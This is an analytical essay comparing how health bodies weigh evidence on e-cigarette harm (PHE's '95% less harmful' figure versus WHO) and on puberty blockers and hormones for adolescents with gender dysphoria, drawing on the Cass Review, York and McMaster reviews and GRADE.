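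This is an estimate by informed people rather than a measured risk. E-cigarettes first went on sale in 2006, so nobody had vaped long enough to show the effects of decades of use. The panel wrote that understanding of their hazards was "at a very early stage", and listed the "lack of hard evidence" on most products and most kinds of harm as a limitation. Where data were lacking, the experts reasoned from what they knew. For example, they gave cigarettes a low score for direct poisoning because hardly anyone dies that way from smoking, and gave e-cigarettes a higher one because someone could get at the liquid in the cartridge.

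The panel also published no range around its scores. On the chart, the 4 for e-cigarettes looks as well supported as the 5 for snus, but only the snus score is backed by studies that followed users for years. The total combines death with dependence, lost income and strained relationships, so "95% less harmful" doesn't mean that vaping kills one-twentieth as many of its users as smoking does.

### The objections

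The best-known early criticism of the estimate was a Lancet editorial, *E-cigarettes: Public Health England's evidence-based confusion* (2015). It pointed out that the BBC had already reported the 95% figure "with certainty", and asked what the supposedly game-changing evidence was. Nutt and colleagues identified three criticisms in the editorial: that the panel lacked evidence, that it relied on its members' opinions, and that the choice of members and their conflicts of interest could have biased it.

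On evidence, they answered that the harm of cigarettes is well documented, and that millions of e-cigarette sales since 2006 with little sign of serious harm are themselves evidence. That is a good argument about poisoning or sudden lung injury but a weak one about cancer, which would not have shown up by then even if vaping caused a lot of it. They also cited studies of biomarkers (substances in blood or urine that indicate exposure or early damage), which they called "broadly reassuring". This is a better answer because biomarkers can be measured before disease appears.

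They said the facilitator guarded against bias by making members justify their scores, and that the results barely changed when they varied the scores and weights. They claimed this made it "impossible" for one biased participant to have any meaningful influence. That may be true, but it doesn't address an outlook shared by most of the panel. The paper reports no formal criterion for recruiting the experts. One of them had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor, and the journal's editors added a note that another had connections with a company linked to British American Tobacco. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but the obvious way to check them would have been to repeat the exercise with a different panel.

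Public Health England replied to its critics in the blog post *E-cigarettes* (2015) with an argument that doesn't depend on the panel. Most of the harmful chemicals in cigarette smoke are absent from e-cigarette vapour, and the rest are mostly at less than 5% of the level in smoke, often a hundredth or a thousandth. This is probably the best reason to believe that vaping is much less dangerous than smoking. It doesn't establish the 95% figure, because a chemical at 5% of the level doesn't necessarily carry 5% of the risk, and flavourings that people swallow safely may have different effects in the lungs.

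In *Invalidity of an Oft-Cited Estimate of the Relative Harms of Electronic Cigarettes*, Eissenberg, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2020) called the 95% figure a "factoid", meaning unreliable information that people repeat until it passes for fact. According to VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*, they thought the figure was out of date because of new devices and liquids, more evidence of potential harm, wider use, and growing evidence that people who vape are more likely to smoke later.

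Clive Bates, who campaigns for harm reduction, objected that their papers show only that the risks "may be non-zero in absolute terms", which PHE had never denied, according to *95% Safer Or Not?* (2020) on the pro-vaping site Planet of the Vapes. He is right about much of their list. Damage to cells in a dish, for instance, is little evidence of how vaping compares with smoking unless someone exposes the same cells to smoke. But the point about devices does affect the comparison, because the panel scored the products of 2013 and many people now use others. Squires, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) note in *Scoping of Policy Impacts for Regulating E-cigarettes (SPIRE)* that newer liquids with nicotine salts deliver nicotine more effectively and are probably more addictive.

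### From "around 95%" to "a small fraction"

Meanwhile, the official wording became stronger. In 2015 Public Health England (PHE) said "around 95%". In its February 2018 *PHE publishes independent expert e-cigarettes evidence review*, a PHE director said "at least 95%", which turns a best estimate into a minimum. PHE repeated this in a campaign film that December. *Public Health England insists e-cigarettes are 95% safer than smoking* (Kmietowicz, 2018) describes how the presenters drew a month's worth of smoke and of vapour through jars of cotton wool. The smoke left the wool brown with tar, and the vapour hardly stained it. This is a fair demonstration of the difference in tar, but it doesn't show whether the right figure is 95% or 80%.

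The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government, reviewed the evidence at about the same time and concluded that e-cigarettes are "likely to be far less harmful" than cigarettes. Public Health England quoted this phrase to support its own position. The phrase does support the claim that e-cigarettes are much less harmful, but it doesn't give a percentage.

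PHE closed in 2021. Its successor, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, published the largest of the English reviews, *Nicotine vaping in England*, in 2022. McNeill's team, which again led the work, wrote that the 95% estimate "remains broadly accurate, at least over short term and medium term periods". They acknowledged that a single figure for so many products and measures can be simplistic, and suggested that it might now be better to say that vaping poses "a small fraction of the risks of smoking". They added that vaping isn't risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked.

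This was a sensible partial retreat, because the toxicology supports "a small fraction" and only the workshop had supplied the more precise figure. Unlike the 2015 headline, the review also limits the claim to the short and medium term. Most of the studies covered effects over those periods, and according to a summary of the review by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (2022), researchers still needed to study people who had vaped for more than 12 months. In October 2025, Squires and colleagues listed long-term harm and harm to people who have never smoked among the gaps in British evidence.

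### Harmful compared with what

Public Health England (PHE) compared vaping both with smoking and with doing neither. In 2015 it wrote that if vaping carried 5% of the risk of smoking, smokers who switched would be far better off, but non-smokers who started would be taking on a substantial new risk. Its *8 things to know about e-cigarettes* (2020) accordingly told smokers to switch completely and people who had never smoked not to start. WHO has also sometimes compared vaping with smoking. According to The News International's *WHO says e-cigarettes ‘harmful’*, WHO called e-cigarettes "undoubtedly harmful" in 2019 but accepted that they expose users to lower levels of toxins than smoking does.

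The two bodies can agree that vaping exposes people to fewer toxins than smoking, that it is more harmful than doing neither, that nicotine is addictive, and that nobody knows the long-term effects. They differ in which of these points they put in the headline.

That choice affects what people believe. McNeill's team reviewed studies of vaping messages and found that telling people about the absolute harms of vaping generally made them more likely to think it is as harmful as smoking, or worse. Telling them about the difference in harm between the two generally corrected this belief. All the studies had a high risk of bias, and many of the warnings were aimed at young people, so the effect on a middle-aged smoker is uncertain. In 2021, only 34% of adult smokers in England knew that vaping is less harmful than smoking, while 32% thought the two were about equally harmful and 12% thought vaping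 was worse.

An AI system that answered a 50-year-old smoker with WHO's "harmful to health and not safe" would be quoting an authority accurately, but could well leave him thinking he may as well keep smoking. Giving "95% less harmful" to a 15-year-old who has never smoked would be no better. In the same review, young people who saw vaping as less harmful than smoking were more likely to take it up. The useful comparison for the teenager is with not vaping. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Article Definitively Refutes Claim that E-Cigarettes are 95% Safer than Cigarettes* likewise says that, for children who vape, the argument about cigarettes "misses the point".

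Neither comparison covers people who both vape and smoke. WHO says that doing both is at least as dangerous as smoking alone, and probably more so. This doesn't contradict PHE's 95% figure, which is for someone who switches completely. But about three in five British vapers still smoked in 2015, so the figure described only a minority of the people who were vaping when PHE announced it. PHE reported in 2021 that the share of vapers who also smoke had fallen since 2012.

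A government deciding how to regulate vapes needs another comparison, between a country with easy access to them and the same country without it. Suppose smoking does 100 units of harm to a person over a lifetime, using neither product does 0, and vaping does some amount in between. A smoker who switches to vaping reduces the country's total harm, and a non-smoker who starts vaping adds to it.

| Harm of vaping (smoking = 100) | Harm removed when a smoker switches | Harm added when a non-smoker starts | New vapers who cancel out one switch |
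|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |

At PHE's figure, vaping reduces total harm as long as fewer than 19 non-smokers start vaping for every smoker who switches. At 20 units, that number falls to four, even though vaping would still be 80% less harmful than smoking. The table also assumes that the smoker would otherwise have kept smoking and that none of the new vapers take up cigarettes. If vaping led 5% of them to smoke instead, about 10 new vapers would cancel out one switch at PHE's figure.

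This helps explain why an English agency and a global one might disagree about policy even if they agreed about toxicity. In England, vaping is concentrated among people who smoke or used to. In PHE's 2021 figures, roughly one in five or six smokers vaped, as did about 11% of former smokers and at most 0.6% of adults who had never smoked. WHO looks at the whole world, and estimates that more than 15 million children aged 13 to 15 vape and that children are on average nine times as likely to vape as adults. By its 2024 count, 88 countries had no minimum age for buying e-cigarettes and 74 had no rules on them at all.

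### Do e-cigarettes reduce smoking?

The two bodies do disagree about whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. PHE says they do, and estimated in 2018 that they could be contributing to at least 20,000 extra successful quits a year in England. The 2022 review cites a regularly updated systematic review by Cochrane, an international network that specialises in such reviews, as showing that vaping is effective for stopping smoking. WHO said in January 2020 that there was not enough evidence that e-cigarettes help people quit, as RTÉ's *'No doubt' e-cigarettes harmful* reported. In 2024 it said more narrowly that e-cigarettes "as consumer products" have not been proven effective "at the population level".

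With the narrower phrase, both can be right. The studies in Cochrane's review measure whether smokers who use e-cigarettes are more likely to quit. A population claim is about what happens when shops sell the devices to anyone who wants one, including people who will use them only where they can't smoke. A product can help smokers quit in the first situation but not in the second, and some observational studies of adults have found no link between vaping and more quitting.

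PHE's evidence from outside trials is weaker than it looks. PHE reported in 2015 that about 13,000 people had used e-cigarettes with the help of a local stop-smoking service and that 65% of them quit. But these people had chosen both the device and the help, so the figure can't show how many would have quit without vaping. The national trend is also hard to attribute to vaping. *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain*, a 2026 comment in a public health journal, reports that smoking among adults fell from 20.2% in 2011 to 9.1% in 2024, when 10.0% vaped. But smoking had already been falling for decades, helped by several other policies. And 20,000 extra quits is about one in 400 of the eight million tobacco users PHE counted in 2015, which would be hard to see in a national trend.

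WHO is inconsistent in a different way. It asks for population-level proof before it will recommend e-cigarettes, but recommends nicotine gum and patches because national authorities have found them safe and effective. WHO could argue that being wrong about gum would do less harm, because gum doesn't attract teenagers. That is a reasonable argument about regulation, but it doesn't justify telling an individual smoker that vaping won't help.

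PHE and WHO are hardest to reconcile in their advice to a smoker for whom patches have failed twice, because that smoker can't follow both. PHE told smokers who had tried and failed to quit to consider vaping. WHO tells people who use any nicotine product to choose proven methods "rather than consumer products that are designed to sustain addiction".

### Do they lead teenagers to smoke?

WHO says that vaping increases the uptake of cigarettes, particularly among young non-smokers, "by nearly 3 times". PHE said in 2018 that the evidence did not support the concern that e-cigarettes lead young people into smoking, because youth smoking was still falling and few young people vaped regularly if they had never smoked.

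The observations behind these claims can both be correct. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers who have never smoked, 50 vape. If 4% of the non-vapers and 12% of the vapers go on to smoke, there will be 38 new smokers among the non-vapers and 6 among the vapers. If vaping caused the whole difference in rates, it created 4 extra smokers per 1,000 teenagers, an effect that higher taxes or a change in fashion could easily hide in the national figures. If the teenagers who vape are the sort who would have tried cigarettes anyway, vaping created no extra smokers, but a survey would still find that vapers took up smoking at three times the rate of non-vapers.

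The disagreement is about whether vaping causes teenagers to smoke, and neither the fall in teenage smoking nor the threefold association between vaping and smoking settles it. WHO goes further than its evidence when it says that vaping "increases" smoking, because it is difficult to adjust for differences between teenagers who vape and those who don't. PHE went too far in treating the fall in smoking as reassurance. The 2022 McNeill review left out the question of whether vaping leads to smoking because Cochrane was already working on it.

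PHE's observation that few young people vaped has also become less accurate. In one survey of 11- to 18-year-olds, vaping rose from 4% in 2021 to 8.6% in 2022, and the share of young vapers who used disposable devices rose from under 8% to over half. Smoking also rose, from 4.1% to 6%, although it had been 6.7% in 2020. The pandemic makes all these comparisons less reliable. Among those who had never smoked, 98.3% still didn't vape, down from 99.2%.

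### The case for precaution and the case for harm reduction

WHO's case starts with the tobacco industry's history of selling "light" and "mild" cigarettes as if they were safer, and of designing products to cheat machine tests. Some of the same companies now sell e-cigarettes. WHO argues that these products vary too widely for anyone to generalise about the risk of the whole category, and that the true level of risk will become clear only with time. It therefore rejects a single percentage. It also distinguishes what it calls genuine harm reduction, in which health agencies run controlled and monitored programmes, from the mass marketing of an addictive product in thousands of flavours. BBC's *Alarming number of people now vape, says WHO* quotes Etienne Krug, a WHO director, as saying e-cigarettes are "hooking kids on nicotine earlier".

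Supporters of harm reduction start with people who already smoke. Smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers and was causing nearly 80,000 deaths a year in England when PHE set out its case. PHE argued that there is "no circumstance" in which continuing to smoke is better for a smoker, and that a national agency could not ignore a product that millions of smokers had taken up on their own. It said it would be tragic if false fears put off people who could have quit. *Nicotine without smoke*, a 2016 report from the Royal College of Physicians, took the same approach at length. In November 2025 more than 40 experts urged WHO to put harm reduction at the centre of its tobacco strategy, according to SunStar's *Global experts press WHO to put harm reduction at the core*.

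Both sides fear a mistake that would be hard to reverse. If vaping turns out to cause serious disease after 30 years, millions of people who would never have smoked will get it. If it doesn't, and official warnings kept smokers from switching, many of them will have died needlessly. Someone on 20 cigarettes a day who waits for better evidence before switching keeps smoking in the meantime, so caution doesn't clearly favour WHO's position, even though vaping is the newer product. The precautionary case is much stronger for teenagers, who have nothing to gain from switching. WHO would be more persuasive if it said plainly how its warning applies to adults who already smoke.

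### Present policy

England and WHO differ less in their practical advice than in their rhetoric. England bans sales to under-18s, limits nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre and requires manufacturers to notify the medicines regulator before they sell a nicotine vape. The UK has also banned disposable vapes. WHO wants all countries that allow e-cigarettes to ban sales to minors and limit nicotine, but it also wants them to ban flavourings and all advertising, and to tax e-cigarettes. About 35 countries had banned e-cigarettes altogether by 2024, and WHO wants such bans enforced rigorously.

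The parties to WHO's tobacco treaty discussed the industry's use of "harm reduction" when they met in Geneva in November 2025. *World Health Organization Explicitly Rejects Harm Reduction in Tobacco Control* (2025), a post on the blog Tobacco Analysis, accuses WHO of endangering millions of lives by its stance. WHO's own paper is a little less absolute than that title, objecting to harm reduction as a reason for light regulation. WHO's 2024 guidance also makes a narrow exception for countries that want to use e-cigarettes to help people quit. Under that guidance, they should first exhaust other proven methods, then regulate the devices as medicines and control the conditions in which people get them.

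England's approach is much broader. Its government runs a national "swap to stop" scheme, and many local services can give free vapes to smokers who are trying to quit, according to ASH. McNeill's team reported in 2022 that the UK had no medicinally licensed vape, so a scheme on WHO's terms could not have supplied any.

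## Youth gender medicine: similar certainty ratings and different recommendations

The bodies that advise on medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria mostly agree that the evidence for it is weak. They disagree about what doctors should do until there is better evidence, so a more careful reading of the existing studies would do less to settle this split than it would to settle the one over mammograms.

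Gender dysphoria is serious distress caused by a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex at birth. Some adolescents who have it take puberty blockers, drugs that stop the body making sex hormones and so halt puberty. The Endocrine Society points out that doctors have used these drugs for more than 40 years in children who start puberty before the age of eight. Those children stop taking them at a normal age for puberty, but most adolescents who take them for gender dysphoria go on to cross-sex hormones (testosterone or oestrogen), which give the body some features of the other sex. Some of the changes, such as a deeper voice, are permanent.

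Around 85% of American adolescents diagnosed with gender dysphoria take neither puberty blockers nor hormones, according to an analysis for Reuters that the Endocrine Society cites. Surgery is uncommon. About 3,600 Americans aged 12 to 18 had gender-related operations between 2016 and 2020, mostly on the chest, according to HealthDay's *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait* (2026). Some were 18 and legally adults.

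### What the Cass Review found and advised

In 2020 NHS England asked Hilary Cass, a former president of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, how it should care for children who question their gender. She consulted the people affected, commissioned systematic reviews from the University of York, and published her final report in April 2024. She was advising a health service on how to run its clinics, so her recommendations don't carry GRADE strengths.

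The York team scored each study with a modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist that covers how researchers chose participants, whether the groups they compared were similar, and how they measured outcomes. The team left low-scoring studies out of its synthesis.

*Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) found 50 studies of puberty blockers and rated one high quality, 25 moderate and 24 low. The studies consistently showed that the drugs suppress puberty. Several also showed that bone density fell during treatment and that children grew less than expected. The results on gender dysphoria, mental health, cognitive development and fertility were too sparse or inconsistent to support a conclusion.

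The results for hormones were somewhat better. *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and Hall, 2024) covered 53 studies, of which one was high quality, 33 were moderate and 19 were low. Patients had the expected physical changes, and their mental health improved over about a year. Most of the mental health studies compared the same patients before and after treatment, so they can't separate the effect of hormones from the effects of therapy, family support or getting older. The review found little evidence on gender dysphoria, body satisfaction or fertility.

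News reports tended to merge the two results. HealthDay's *Evidence Lacking for Gender Dysphoria Treatments for Teens* (2024) covers both reviews under one headline. That headline fairly describes the overall quality of the research but obscures the difference between "no conclusion" on blockers and "may improve mental health" on hormones.

Cass advised the NHS to offer blockers only within a research trial. She would keep hormones available from 16, but with extreme caution and a clear reason for not waiting until 18. She also recommended that a national panel of specialists discuss every case in which a clinic is considering medical treatment. *Implications of the Cass Review for health policy governing gender medicine* describes the main thrust of her advice as moving care towards ordinary psychological treatment from local services with broad skills in adolescent mental health. She didn't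 propose a ban on medical transition, and she wrote that "for some, the best outcome will be transition".

English policy on blockers has since become stricter. In December 2024, the government indefinitely extended its ban on new prescriptions for gender dysphoria outside research. NHS England (2026) also revisited the evidence on hormones, setting out to compare oestrogen with psychological support, social transition (living as the other gender without medical treatment) and no intervention. Families have to choose between these options, but few of the older studies compare them.

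### The American societies

The Endocrine Society published its guideline in 2017 and still defends it. The guideline advises against any drug treatment before puberty. It suggests blockers once puberty has begun for adolescents whose dysphoria is intense and long-lasting and has worsened with puberty, if they want treatment and their parents consent. It recommends hormones only after a mental health professional has confirmed that the dysphoria persists and that the patient has the capacity to consent, which the society says usually comes at about 16.

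The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) supports access to the same treatments in a 2018 policy statement. *US paediatric leaders back gender affirming approach while also ordering evidence review* (Block, 2023) reports that the statement recommends "developmentally appropriate healthcare", including medical and surgical treatment. In 2022 the AAP told The BMJ that the statement was based on a "rigorous evidence review". In August 2023 its board reaffirmed the statement and authorised a systematic review. *AAP reaffirms gender-affirming care policy, authorizes systematic review of evidence* (Wyckoff, 2023) reported that an updated policy and two companion reports would follow.

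It was odd for the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) to reaffirm its policy before doing the review meant to inform it, though the board may have feared that suspending the policy would look like a reversal. Two and a half years later, the AAP's *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) still attached the 2018 statement and the 2023 reaffirmation as the academy's guidance.

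The American Society of Plastic Surgeons was the first large American society to change course. In February 2026 it advised surgeons to delay breast, genital and facial surgery until a patient is at least 19. It relied partly on the Cass Review and on a report from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to The Advocate's *Two medical associations update their recommendations on gender-affirming care for trans youth*. The society said its advice wasn't a new clinical practice guideline and that it opposed criminal penalties for doctors.

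The American Medical Association's (AMA) position is less clear. The day after the surgeons' announcement, it said that, without clear evidence, surgery on minors "should be generally deferred to adulthood". In March its chairman, David Aizuss, wrote that the response was meant "to preserve — not diminish — access" to care and that AMA policy still called such care medically necessary, according to Newsmax's *AMA Walks Back Remarks on Teen Gender Surgeries* (2026). Its House of Delegates then adopted a policy that supports treatment, explicitly includes surgery and sets no minimum age, according to City Journal's *The American Medical Association Digs in Its Heels on Pediatric Gender Transition*, an opinion piece against the policy. An AI system asked for the AMA's view on surgery could have quoted it accurately in both February and July and given different answers.

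Attorneys general from twenty states cited the February statement to argue that if weak evidence is a reason to defer surgery, it is also a reason to stop supporting blockers and hormones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *The Battle Over Youth Gender Medicine*. (The institute is a conservative think tank that employs a co-author of the federal report.) The argument works against anyone who opposes surgery only because the evidence is weak. But the effects of delay also differ between treatments. A 16-year-old who wants chest surgery can have much the same operation at 19, while a blocker can't undo a puberty that has already happened. Hormones fall somewhere in between.

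Most other American medical societies still support access. The Endocrine Society counts more than 20 that back the 2017 guideline, including the American Psychiatric Association. Manhattan Institute's *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More* names only two that disagree, the plastic surgeons and the American College of Pediatricians. The College is a small, socially conservative group that readers easily confuse with the AAP, and its opposition isn't new.

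### Where the ratings agree and differ

A team at McMaster University in Canada, where much of GRADE originated, published two further reviews in 2025. Both searched the literature up to September 2023. *Puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in youth* included 10 studies, and *Gender affirming hormone therapy for individuals with gender dysphoria aged <26 years* included 24. The team used GRADE, so they rated certainty about each effect rather than the quality of each study. A dozen studies that York would rate as moderate quality can still leave very low certainty about an effect if none has a good comparison group.

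| Outcome | Blockers, York | Blockers, McMaster certainty | Hormones, York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender dysphoria | Limited or inconsistent evidence | Very low | Limited evidence |
| Depression and mental health | Limited or inconsistent evidence | Very low | Some improvement over about a year |
| Bone health | Density fell in several studies | Very low | Inconsistent results |

For hormones, the McMaster team rated certainty very low for most outcomes and concluded it couldn't rule out either benefit or harm. In 2017, the Endocrine Society's panel had graded the evidence behind its main recommendations on adolescents as low, and the evidence for starting hormones before 16 as very low. So the society and its critics are at most about one step apart on a four-step scale. A very low rating doesn't mean a treatment fails, and it applies to possible harms such as bone loss as well as possible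 benefits such as relief from depression.

Disputes remain over which studies should count. York and McMaster set different age limits and admitted different study designs. Their search dates matter too, because York's search ended in April 2022, before the New England Journal of Medicine published the best-known American study of hormones (Chen and colleagues, 2023). That study followed 315 young people aged 12 to 20 for two years. On average their satisfaction with their appearance and with life rose, and depression and anxiety fell, though not clearly among those born male. Two participants died by suicide. The study had no untreated group, so nobody can say how many of these changes the hormones caused.

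*Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, from South Africa, objects that both York and McMaster used narrow inclusion criteria and gave transgender young people no substantive say in which outcomes counted. It also notes that the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group sceptical of these treatments, commissioned the McMaster work. It contrasts York and McMaster with an earlier review of nine studies of blockers, which reported less depression, better relations with peers, and stable or improved suicidality. The earlier review described its studies as widely varying in quality, with short follow-up, and York found much the same kind of literature too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Summarising reported results will usually give a more favourable picture than assessing the strength of the evidence.

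The choice of outcome may matter even more. There is good evidence that puberty blockers stop puberty, but nobody knows whether they relieve depression. Supporters can reasonably say that an adolescent who wants to avoid a deep voice is asking for a physical result, which the drug delivers. Sceptics answer that health services justify these treatments as relief from distress, so researchers have to measure distress. The sceptics seem right about a publicly funded service, but a patient may value the physical result for itself, and a review that treats it only as a means to better mood scores leaves that out.

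Unpublished results may also bias the evidence. According to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*, the New York Times reported in October 2024 that Johanna Olson-Kennedy, a prominent American clinician in the field, had held back results showing that blockers did not affect participants' mental health. A single missing study can change an average in a literature this small, though one case doesn't show that withholding results is common.

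A few reviewers reject the low ratings. The American Psychiatric Association has recommended a 2024 report from the University of Utah's Drug Regimen Review Center, which concluded that the evidence supports the treatments as effective and safe. Utah's reading of the studies conflicts with McMaster's, since the same evidence can't both establish a benefit and leave it very uncertain.

### The critiques of Cass and York

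Two critiques of the Cass Review recur in the societies' statements. Meredithe McNamara and colleagues published the first in July 2024 through a project at Yale Law School, and Chris Noone and colleagues published the second in a methodology journal in 2025. Both objected to how the York team judged quality. McNamara's group complained that York did not use GRADE, and Noone's group objected that the team had registered one appraisal tool in advance and then used another.

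The complaint that York switched tools after registration is fair, because switching lets reviewers choose a tool after seeing the studies. But McMaster used GRADE and its ratings were no higher, so York's choice of tool probably didn't cause the low ratings.

York's synthesis used 60 of its 103 studies, the two it rated high quality and the 58 it rated moderate, and left out the other 43, or about 42%. A cruder charge that spread online, that Cass had thrown out 98% of the research, counted only the two high-quality studies as used. Critics can still object that the reviewers could have kept the 43 and given them less weight. Doing so probably would not have helped the case for treatment, since the excluded studies were the most open to bias.

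McNamara's group also accused Cass of a double standard, because much of paediatrics rests on low-certainty evidence and health services don't restrict all of it to trials. Defenders of Cass reply that few other treatments combine weak evidence with possible infertility in a physically healthy adolescent. That is a good point, but it moves the argument from the quality of the studies to the seriousness of the possible harms, and a panel can't use York's quality scores to decide how much weight to give those harms.

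Ronny Cheung and colleagues answered the Yale critique in *Gender medicine and the Cass Review* (2024). They argued that it misrepresented the York reviews and had been shaped by litigation in the United States, where lawyers were already using Cass in court. Such a motive wouldn't by itself make the critique wrong, but it would be a reason to check its claims against the York reviews. The Endocrine Society cites the British Medical Association's concerns about "weaknesses in the methodologies" of Cass and the association's July 2024 decision to evaluate the review, but a decision to evaluate isn't a finding against Cass.

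The Endocrine Society argues more convincingly that the Cass Review and its own guideline overlap. Both call for individual assessment and accept that some adolescents should receive medical treatment. They differ most over puberty blockers, which the society would offer in ordinary care and the Cass Review only in a trial. On hormones at 16 or 17, they differ mainly in how much justification a doctor needs before starting treatment.

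### Acting on weak evidence

A low certainty rating doesn't determine what a panel should recommend. Suppose a treatment helps a given adolescent with probability p and otherwise harms them, and a panel gives the harm k times the weight of the benefit. The panel should favour treatment when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 75% if k is 3 and 25% if k is one-third.

If the studies are so weak that p could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the first panel rejects treatment at every value in that range and the second supports it at every value. Only a panel with k close to 1 needs better evidence to decide. This is a simplification, because real treatments can help and harm the same person, but it explains how two bodies can accept the same very low rating and both sound sure.

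The Endocrine Society has been fairly open about how it weighed benefits and harms when its guideline suggested puberty blockers. It gave the most weight to patients' mental well-being, somewhat less to preventing unwanted physical changes, and the least to possible harm from starting the drugs early. A panel that reversed that order could accept every study the society cites and still advise against the drugs.

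The case against treatment starts with its possible harms. According to Angelus News, Kathleen McDeavitt, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the federal report, lists lower bone density, infertility and underdeveloped genitals, along with possible effects on cognition and sexual function. She also notes that nobody has run a randomised trial of these treatments in minors. Sceptics doubt that blockers only give children more time to decide, because 43 of the 44 children who completed the course in the English clinic's own study went on to hormones. Supporters reply that the clinic had selected children with persistent dysphoria, so nearly all of them would be expected to continue. The study had no comparison group, so its results fit both explanations.

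Withholding treatment can also do harm, and the strongest argument for treatment is that puberty continues while researchers gather better evidence. The Endocrine Society argues that an adolescent who goes without blockers may develop an Adam's apple or breasts and later need surgery that early treatment would have avoided. For someone who will transition as an adult, the delay is a large and permanent harm, but clinicians can't reliably identify those adolescents in advance. Sceptics add that psychological care keeps more options open. It does preserve fertility, but it doesn't prevent the permanent changes of an unwanted puberty.

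Both campaigns usually make claims about suicide with too little caution. The American Psychiatric Association says that researchers have linked withholding treatment with higher rates of depression, anxiety and suicidality. Cass found that the evidence didn't support the claim that hormones reduce deaths by suicide. Such deaths are rare even in this group, so the existing studies couldn't have detected a moderate reduction, much as the mammography trials couldn't detect a change in deaths from all causes. The evidence doesn't justify telling parents either that treatment will prevent a suicide or that it has no effect on suicide.

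Patients, families and doctors should make treatment decisions together, "not politicians", said Andrew Racine, the AAP's president, according to HealthDay. City Journal counters that respect for a patient's choice doesn't override a doctor's duty to avoid harm. Adults may consent to treatments with uncertain results, and a 16-year-old with supportive parents can understand a good deal of uncertainty. Decisions about fertility are harder, because a 12-year-old has little basis for predicting whether they will want children at 30. Autonomy is therefore a stronger argument for hormones at 16 than for blockers at 12.

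Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, co-authored the McMaster reviews. In August 2025 he and colleagues publicly objected to governments using those reviews to justify bans. They argued that forbidding care because certainty is low violates the principle that doctors and patients should decide together, and that patients' autonomy deserves particular weight when the evidence is poor. Guyatt is an authority on what GRADE implies, and GRADE has no rule that low certainty forbids treatment. But the extra weight on autonomy is his own value judgment, and a panel that gave more weight to possible infertility could follow GRADE and still advise against treatment.

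### The case for trials

Because the evidence was uncertain, Cass recommended offering puberty blockers only in research. Researchers at King's College London designed a trial called PATHWAYS, in which some children would start blockers at once and others after a year. It has not yet produced results.

Opponents of this policy say that families aren't really volunteering for a trial if joining is the only way to get the drug. The Endocrine Society raises a wider ethical concern about assigning treatment by chance rather than by need. A delayed-start trial reduces that concern because every participant eventually gets the drug, but families still have to join to get it. Participants can also tell whether their puberty has stopped, so their expectations could influence how they report their mood.

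In *Early Access to Testosterone Therapy in Transgender and Gender-Diverse Adults Seeking Masculinization*, Brendan Nolan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 64 adults to start testosterone immediately or after three months, which was no longer than the usual wait. After three months, those who had started immediately had less gender dysphoria, depression and suicidality than those still waiting. The study can't settle the questions about minors because it followed only adults, and only for three months, but it weakens the claim that randomised trials in this field are unworkable.

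Some sceptics of treatment also oppose trials, saying that the known risks are too serious to justify enrolling children. If they are right about the balance of risk, a trial would be unethical. But they need to explain why they are so confident about the harms when reviewers rate that evidence as low certainty too.

The AMA wants more trials while keeping the treatments available. City Journal calls it paradoxical to describe a treatment as evidence-based and also ask for research to validate it. But doctors routinely study treatments already in use, and there is nothing wrong with that. The phrase "medically necessary" is harder to defend, because it suggests that the trials would only confirm what the AMA already knows.

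### When GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence

The Endocrine Society made a conditional recommendation for puberty blockers based on low-certainty evidence, which follows GRADE's usual rule. It made a strong recommendation for hormones, also based on low-certainty evidence, and a strong recommendation for starting hormones before 16 in compelling cases, based on very low-certainty evidence.

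The Endocrine Society replies that GRADE panels "can make strong recommendations based on low to very low quality evidence". That is correct, but GRADE's guidance since 2013 has described five situations in which it is appropriate:

- The patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that the treatment helps.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is well established, which justifies a strong recommendation against.
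- Two options may be equally good, and one is clearly less harmful or expensive.
- Two options are clearly equally good, and one may be more harmful.
- A treatment has a well-established modest benefit but may cause a catastrophe, which again justifies a strong recommendation against.

Supporters of treatment could appeal to the first situation only if they showed that gender dysphoria is life-threatening in the relevant sense and that hormones probably reduce the danger. Cass's finding on suicide makes that difficult. Opponents could appeal to the second, but they would need good evidence of serious harm in these patients, and the evidence for several of the harms they list comes from other uses of the drugs or from basic biology. Their strongest example is infertility after early blockers followed by hormones, because the biology gives strong reason to expect it. That risk is much less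 certain for a 17-year-old who has already gone through puberty.

The evidence on hormones seems to fit a conditional recommendation, for or against, better than a strong one. The society can partly defend its strong recommendation by pointing to the wording, which is to start hormones at a gradually increasing dose after a team has confirmed persistent dysphoria and capacity to consent. One can read that as strong advice about safeguards that leaves open the choice to treat. The recommendation also covers only adolescents who already ask for hormones, so a panel might expect most of them to want treatment. But some might change their minds after discussing its uncertainties.

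The society also makes strong recommendations on weak evidence outside gender medicine. In *The Endocrine Society Guidelines*, Juan Brito and colleagues (2013) examined its guidelines on many conditions and found 121 strong recommendations that rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Only 35 of these fitted one of GRADE's exceptional situations. This counts against the idea that the society lowered its standards for transgender patients in particular, but it raises doubts about its standards in general.

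### Other European verdicts

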